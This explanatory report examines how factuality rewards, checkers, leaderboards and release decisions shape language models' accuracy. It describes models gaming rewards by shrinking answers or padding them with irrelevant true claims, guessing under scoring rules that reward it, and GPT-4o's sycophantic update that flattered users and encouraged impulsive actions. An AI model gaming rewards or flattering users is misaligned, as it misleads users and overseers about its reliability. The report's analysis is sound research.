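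Rewards for helpfulness added false claims in a different way, by making answers longer. Lin and colleagues trained the much larger Llama 2 70B on human-written answers, then on pairs of answers that the model itself had judged for how well they followed instructions. After the second step, its biographies contained on average 3.5 more true claims and 8.2 more false ones, so only about 30% of the additional claims were true. On a set of general factual questions, the share of true claims rose slightly, from 38.6% to 41.6%, but each answer contained more false claims than before.

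To fix both problems, Lin and colleagues first identified the prompts that call for facts, such as a request for a history of coffee but not one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For factual prompts, they used the model's own answers as training examples and added preference pairs based on fact checks. Compared with ordinary training, this produced biographies with slightly more true claims (25.9 instead of 24.6) and fewer false ones (28.5 instead of 35.0). An automated judge rated the new model about as helpful as the ordinary one. When they trained without the preference pairs about helpfulness, using only those about factuality, the judge preferred the result just 40.8% of the time.

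These models are long out of date, but researchers are still working on the data problem. When a winning answer contains errors, ordinary DPO makes them more probable along with the rest of the answer. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by learning only from the correct sentences of winning answers and the incorrect sentences of losing ones. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) corrects pairs in which the preference conflicts with the facts, using labels for whole answers. This takes less labeling work but is less exact.

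### Gaining precision by saying less

Newer methods often check the model's answers as it writes them during reinforcement learning, so the details of the reward matter more. Suppose the reward is precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true. If a model has a 99% chance of being right about one claim and a 95% chance for each of thirty others, it gets the highest expected reward by stating only the first.

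Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured this effect with an even stricter reward, which gives an answer 1 point if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise. They also wrote a rubric for each question, which is a checklist of the information a good answer should include. The table shows results for a small DeepSeek model, averaged over four tests.

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist score | Factual sentences per answer |
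|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| Support only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| Checklist only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |

The support-only reward more than doubled the share of answers in which every sentence was supported, but the model may not have become any more reliable, because its answers also shrank from 19.4 sentences to 8.6. If every sentence has the same, independent chance of being supported, that change in length alone would raise the share from 20.6% to about 50%. The calculation is rough, because errors tend to cluster in some answers, but it shows that shorter answers could explain most of the gain. In early runs, the answers shrank so quickly that Wang and colleagues had to add a penalty for very short ones. Greater caution may also explain part of the gain from Google's factuality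 training for Gemini.

When the checklist was the only reward, the model wrote much more and made more mistakes. The combined reward was based 50% on support, 40% on the checklist and 10% on an automated judge's view of whether the answer was better than the original model's. With this reward, the model's answers covered more than the original model's and were more often free of unsupported sentences, but had only slightly fewer factual sentences. Qwen3-4B, another small model, showed the same pattern, though the combined reward helped it less.

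### Rewards for detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* used a more general reward that doesn't require a checklist for every question:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW.

The first term is close to precision, the second rewards the number of true claims, and W is 1 if an automated judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. VeriScore, an automatic check, supplies F and T by extracting claims and looking for support in Google results. Training requires checking every new answer, so the researchers had to cut the time per check from about two minutes to under five seconds.

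Adding 1 to T prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims, but it also discourages very short answers. A single true claim now scores 1/2, while ten true claims score 10/11. The detail term further encourages longer answers. For an answer with 20 true claims out of 24, the first term alone rewards adding another claim only if it is more than 80% likely to be true. With λ at 0.1, that threshold falls to about 71%, so the model is rewarded for including less certain claims.

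Neither of these terms depends on the question. In an early experiment, when the researchers asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term is meant to prevent such digressions.

Llama 3.1 8B was trained with different versions of the reward and tested on six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

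| Terms in the reward | Precision | True claims | False or unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

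The model trained without the relevance term had the highest precision and made plenty of true claims, but GPT-4o chose its answers less often because many of those claims were irrelevant. Adding the term lowered precision by a few points and made the answers useful again. DPO on fact-checked pairs reached almost the same precision (67.8%), but GPT-4o chose its answers only 37.8% of the time.

The relevance term brings back a judgment of overall quality, which may favor style. Wang and colleagues told their judge to consider structure and clarity and not to focus on factuality. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further by adding a length penalty and a reward model trained on general preferences. In such a system, fact checks limit the reward for a well-written falsehood, but good style still increases the reward.

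*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) subtracts a fixed amount, ε, from the reward for each claim. A true claim earns 1 − ε and a false one loses ε, so a claim that is true with probability p earns p − ε on average. If ε is 0.7, for example, ten claims that are each 90% likely to be true earn 2 points on average, and adding ten that are each 60% likely to be true loses 1. Unlike with a reward for precision, the standard for adding a claim doesn't rise when the other claims are more accurate. Trivial true claims would still earn points, so an answer must also pass tests for whether it is relevant and whether its claims can be checked. If it fails any of these tests, its total reward is −1.

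### Do the gains hold up?

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods, including *FLAME* and the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They first followed each original design as closely as they could, then applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B and ran the same tests on the resulting models. They could not fully reproduce the published results of any method. On the common tests, none of the resulting models was substantially more accurate than the model without this training.

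Amatya and colleagues' version of *FLAME* produced more accurate biographies, with a FActScore of 54.2%, higher than the published 47.9%. But it won only 37.7% of comparisons on general instructions, while the original won 51.2%. Their results therefore didn't support the claim that *FLAME* improves accuracy without making the model less helpful, although they had to use different reward models because the originals were never released.

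*Learning to Reason for Factuality* raised the precision of biographies from 25.9% to 47.1% in its original experiment. In the common test, precision barely changed, going from 35.1% to 34.2%. But this run used only about a tenth of the original training and adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The result shows that the method doesn't work with training this limited, but it is only weak evidence of what the full training would do.

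Some apparent gains came from giving shorter answers or declining more questions. The FAITH method had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4%, because its answers shrank to about one word and contained 0.4 supported claims on average. On a set of short factual questions, *FLAME* raised accuracy on the questions it attempted from 18.1% to 21.5%, but it also declined to answer slightly more often, and its overall share of correct answers fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.

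Amatya and colleagues also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with the *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reward, and showed that the reward rose with the number of such claims. They call this reward hacking. However, irrelevant claims were at least as common with the other methods that produced long answers, so the reward may not have caused them.

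### Errors in the checker

A model trained on a fact checker's verdicts also learns the checker's mistakes. Two of the researchers in the reproduction study labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. When they agreed on a label, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. At these rates, if VeriScore accepts 60 of an answer's 100 claims, about 72 of the 100 are actually supported.

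Most of VeriScore's mistakes penalize true claims. It treats a true claim as unsupported if its search finds no evidence, which is probably more common for obscure subjects and recent events. Training a model to score well on VeriScore could therefore make it avoid claims about these topics, even when it has them right. *FARCA* (2026) identifies unreliable factual feedback as a key obstacle to this kind of training and tries to account for how reliable each signal is.

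The choice of source can matter more than the training method. When Amatya and colleagues checked each biography against its subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision fell by about twenty points and the ranking of the methods changed. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims supported by the web search. *Thomson* (2026) describes a much larger training system, in which one check compares each claim only with the citations in its own paragraph. This encourages a model to cite its sources, but the check marks a claim without a citation as uncited even if it is true.

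Biographies are relatively easy to check because Wikipedia covers many well-known people and most facts about them aren't in dispute. A question about the causes of a war or the best treatment for a rare disease may have no source that settles it, in which case a checker can only determine whether some page agrees with the answer. Better checking also can't supply facts that a model never learned. After training with any of the rewards that Wang and colleagues tested, more than 99% of the biographies Qwen wrote from memory contained at least one unsupported sentence.

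People still have to decide what counts as a good answer and whether the software measures it. For the checklists in *From Refuse to Richness*, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote drafts and a third model merged them, which saves a lot of labor but leaves the choice of essential facts to the models. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* did not include a human check of its results because of the cost.

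Careful human labels are imperfect too. The two researchers who labeled the 300 claims agreed on only 78% of them. Still, if VeriScore is typical, a developer could catch most of the software's mistakes by having people review only the claims it rejected.

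## How ratings used only for measurement change models

The training experiments used ratings or fact checks to change the models directly. Ratings used only to measure systems, as Google says its raters' scores are, can still change what users get by affecting selection, the choice of which model to keep.

### Choosing the best-rated candidate

Suppose a developer trains ten candidate models in slightly different ways, has raters score samples of their answers, and releases the candidate with the highest average rating. If the candidates' ratings follow a bell curve, the winner's rating will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. This gap grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 0.56 standard deviations with two to 2.0 with 27 and 2.5 with 100.

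The winner will also tend to be above average in anything that correlates with the ratings:

expected change in a quality = its correlation with the ratings × the winner's lead.

If ratings correlate at 0.6 with an appealing style and 0.2 with accuracy, picking the highest-rated of ten models raises style by 0.6 × 1.54 = 0.92 standard deviations and accuracy by 0.2 × 1.54 = 0.31. So selecting on ratings that mostly reflect style can still make the released model a little more accurate. If the correlation with accuracy is zero, selection leaves accuracy unchanged on average, and if the correlation is −0.2, accuracy falls by 0.31 standard deviations.

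These figures depend on the candidates varying independently, their qualities following bell curves, and ratings having a linear relationship with each quality. They are also in standard deviations, which will probably be small if the candidates share most of their training. If the standard deviation of factual precision is one percentage point, a gain of 0.31 standard deviations raises a model's precision from 90% to about 90.3%, which a developer might not notice. But if the developer repeats the process ten times, each time building equally varied candidates from the last winner, the gain adds up to about three points. With a correlation of −0.2, the developer would lose about three points instead.

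Ratings can correlate negatively with accuracy even if raters value accuracy. Suppose a candidate's rating is 0.6 times its style plus 0.2 times its accuracy, plus noise, with everything measured in standard deviations. Suppose also that style and accuracy correlate at −0.4, perhaps because candidates with more appealing style write longer, less accurate answers. The correlation between ratings and accuracy is then 0.2 + 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.04. Selecting candidates by rating would very slightly reduce accuracy, even though raters give higher scores to accurate answers when the style is the same.

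Selection usually has a weaker effect than training because it can't produce behavior that none of the candidates has. It can still favor the candidate that has learned the most from a biased reward model.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Selection can also favor models that guess, if the scoring rule rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models reward it. These tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty.

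"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that invented facts originate in pre-training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but that would lower its score on most tests.

Suppose two versions of a model have learned the same facts. Their best answer is 95% likely to be right on 60 of 100 questions and 30% likely to be right on the other 40. One version always answers, and the other responds "I don't know" to the 40 hard questions.

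| Version | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Ordinary score | Score with a penalty of 3 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 69 | 31 | 0 | 69 | −24 |
| Admits when it is unsure | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 48 |

A developer who chooses between the versions by the ordinary score will keep the first, even though 31% of its answers are wrong, compared with 5% for the second.

A penalty for errors can reverse this choice. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs k points and "I don't know" earns 0, then an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

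p − (1 − p)k.

This is above zero when p is greater than k/(1 + k). For answering to be worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the penalty k must be t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake), and 9 for 0.9.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to the tests that developers already care about and stating the threshold in the instructions. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10 but may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

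Google's own figures show how much the scoring rule matters. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, gave 15 models short factual questions to answer from memory. The last column of the table subtracts one point per error from their results, counting every attempted answer that wasn't correct as an error.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer | Correct minus wrong |
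|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 1.4% | 54.2 |
| o3 | 57.0% | 41.1% | 1.9% | 15.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 13.3% | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | 64.3% | 5.1% | −33.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.6% | −0.4 |

On ordinary accuracy, o3 narrowly beats GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores almost twice as high as GPT-5 mini. The penalty reverses both rankings. Cheng and colleagues still use ordinary accuracy as their main measure, though they acknowledge that guessing is the best strategy for it. They also publish each model's accuracy on the questions it attempted.

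The same results suggest that the incentive to guess isn't overwhelming. OpenAI released GPT-5 even though it declined more questions than the earlier o3, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45.1%. Companies that cared only about ordinary accuracy would have little reason to release models like these. Kalai and colleagues argue from mathematics and a survey of benchmarks. They didn't train models under different scoring rules, so the size of the effect is unknown.

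A penalty also works only if a model can estimate its own chance of being right. A model that is wrongly confident about everything will keep answering. Kalai and colleagues admit that their framework simplifies a lot. It treats all errors as equally serious, counts a whole biography as wrong if it contains one falsehood, and doesn't deal with hedges or clarifying questions. Many users would prefer a clearly labeled guess to a bare "I don't know".

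Human raters could make the incentive stronger, because they will miss some wrong guesses that an answer key would catch. If raters notice a share q of errors and give the rest full credit, the penalty has to rise to

(t/(1 − t) + 1 − q) / q.

With a threshold of 0.75 and raters who notice half the errors, the penalty for a noticed error must be (3 + 0.5)/0.5 = 7 points instead of 3. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models.

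### Removing style from public votes

LMArena, now called Arena, is the best-known public example of selection by human preference. The site turns visitors' votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, and companies use the scores to compare versions of their models.

In August 2024, the site's operators tried to separate style from the rest of what voters liked. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the formula: length, headers, bold text and lists. The probability that answer A wins becomes

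σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Here β is a model's score after the adjustment, z is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, and γ is how much that feature affects votes. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total for both answers. A 20-token difference therefore gives a z of 0.02 when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 20 and 40.

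Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival and always writes twice as much. Its lead is 0.405 on the logistic scale. If γ for length is 0.9, length accounts for 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.30 of that lead. If the answers were equally long, the lead would be 0.105, and the model would win only about 53% of votes.

After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. LMArena's later post *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of an answer to the adjustment.

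Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational. A longer answer may win because it explains its reasoning, so removing the effect of length can also remove credit for real quality. More importantly for accuracy, nobody checks the facts in a vote. If voters don't notice a wrong date, the error doesn't lower the model's score, with or without the adjustment. Style control can make length less useful for winning, but developers can't use it to find out which of two equally popular models makes fewer errors.

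### Testing many versions in private

A highly rated model may differ from the one people can use, as Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed. The version on the leaderboard was called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, updated their rules, and said they would add the public version.

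It isn't clear how Meta customized the model, so the case could involve training on preferences as well as selection. The operators' statement includes no measurement of factual accuracy, but it shows that a company had a reason to build a version for voters, and that this version differed enough from the public one to need its own score.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that testing several versions went well beyond one model. They analyzed about two million comparisons involving 243 models. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Companies could test these versions anonymously and didn't have to publish the scores of the ones they dropped. The researchers disclose that some of them work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and has models on the leaderboard.

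Picking the highest of several scores exaggerates a model's quality, because the highest score is partly luck. To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059.

Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals and differed no more than chance would explain. It also objected that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation in their simulation of the benefit of testing many versions. The paper gives this benefit as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrived. It said that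 any company could test several versions, and that helping companies find their best model was good.

Both sides are right about part of the effect. Suppose chance gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly what the intervals for the identical copies imply. If a company tests 27 identical models, the top score will be about 20 points above the average, and that lead will disappear with new votes. If the models' true popularity also has a standard deviation of 10 points, the top score will be about 28 points above the average, and half of that lead will come from real differences in popularity.

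The part of the chosen model's lead that reflects real preference matters more for accuracy. New votes will confirm that people prefer the model, but if they prefer it for its length or tone, the company has still selected for length or tone. Arena's defense covers whether the scores are fair, but not what kind of model companies choose by using them.

Companies can also train on data from the site. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of this data in a model's training examples from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses an automated judge, so the result may not apply to human votes.

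Arena still allows companies to test several versions of a model before release. Under its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena shares the results privately after at least 1,000 votes and marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Under rules last updated on April 30, 2026, a company that publishes a score before a model is available must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes the model until it can be tested again. These rules address lucky scores and swapped models, but a company can still choose the version voters like most.

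### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered and agreed with users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how user ratings influenced the update's training and the decision to release it.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had already said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

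Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares users' responses to two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It finished the rollout on April 25, changed the model's hidden instructions late on April 27 to reduce the sycophancy, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

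Training probably created most of the behavior, since a release decision can't change how a finished model answers, only whether the model reaches the public. OpenAI could have stopped the release without changing its reward signals, or kept thumbs ratings out of training and still used them to choose between versions. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of the other changes.

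The A/B test was a poor safeguard partly because it measured something close to what the training had rewarded. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and how much people use the model. A model that has learned to get more thumbs-up ratings should do well on these tests, whether it has become more helpful or just more agreeable. The expert testers were useful because they judged something the A/B test did not measure.

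The episode is good evidence that ratings can make a model more agreeable, but weak evidence that they make it less accurate. OpenAI said the model validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, but it didn't report any change in the model's rate of factual errors. A model can praise a user's business plan excessively without getting any facts wrong. Still, Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to be warm accept more of their users' false beliefs, so an increase in errors is plausible.

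OpenAI also disclosed that it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, not to block releases. It has since promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

### Using factual tests as a counterweight

A developer can also test accuracy separately and refuse to release a version that fails, however much people like it. FACTS Grounding, the benchmark that Google cited in defense of its rule for non-expert raters, could serve as such a test.

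Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) describes a test with 1,719 examples, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request such as a summary or a question. The model must answer using only the document. Automated judges first check whether the answer properly addresses the request, then fail it if it contains even one claim the document doesn't support. The first check stops a model from scoring well with safe but useless answers, such as saying that a company's revenue fell because it "faced challenges". The best model at launch, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6%.

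A year later, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) added three tests: short questions answered from memory, harder questions that require web search, and questions about images. It also replaced the judges for the grounding test. Kaggle, Google's data science platform, runs the tests and keeps some questions private so developers can't train on them.

In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average, 68.8%, and no model reached 70%. It scored 83.8% on the search test, up from 63.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also did much better when answering from memory. But it scored 69.0% on the grounding test, below the older model's 74.2%. A developer who looked only at the average would not see this decline.

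The image test shows how a combined score can hide a loss of factual precision. An answer passes only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts none of the known ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher overall than GPT-5 (46.9% versus 44.1%) because it included more of the essential facts, but its answers were free of contradictions less often (58.8% versus 64.7%). Choosing models by overall score can therefore favor factual recall over precision.

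The most recent scores available are from March 2026, reported in Doroshenko's AI benchmark newsletter, The Aggregate Digest. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with an average of 67.7%, including 85.6% on the search test and 78.9% on questions from memory. GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.2%. The leading average is lower than December's, so the two sets of results may not be directly comparable. Both sets also predate the strongest current models, which may do considerably better.

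FACTS relies heavily on automated judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only judge for the questions that models must answer from memory, and it compares each answer with one that people have verified. The grounding test is harder to grade, and its current judges are Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

Cheng and colleagues compared these judges with human ratings of 320 answers, of which people had accepted 252 and rejected 68. The published results imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 33 of the answers that people had rejected and 42 of those they had accepted, while GPT-5 rejected 46 and 69. A judge that approved every answer would have agreed with people 79% of the time, more often than either model did.

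Judges like these make real improvements look smaller. On average, the two judges accept about 78% of good answers and 42% of bad ones. If those rates hold, a model that improves from 70% to 80% good answers gains only about 3.6 points on the test. The judges might also make different mistakes with different models, which could make the ranking wrong.

Even an imperfect accuracy test can help, though. In the earlier example of ten candidates whose ratings correlate at 0.2 with accuracy, releasing the best-rated one raises accuracy by 0.31 standard deviations. If the developer first uses a perfect test to discard the five least accurate candidates, the gain is about 0.8, and the released model's rating falls only from 1.54 standard deviations above average to about 1.3. If the test correlates at just 0.5 with true accuracy, the accuracy gain is still almost 0.6.

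A developer gets this benefit only if it follows the accuracy test when the test and the ratings conflict. Google's announcements present FACTS as a public benchmark and don't describe a minimum score that a new Gemini model must reach before release.
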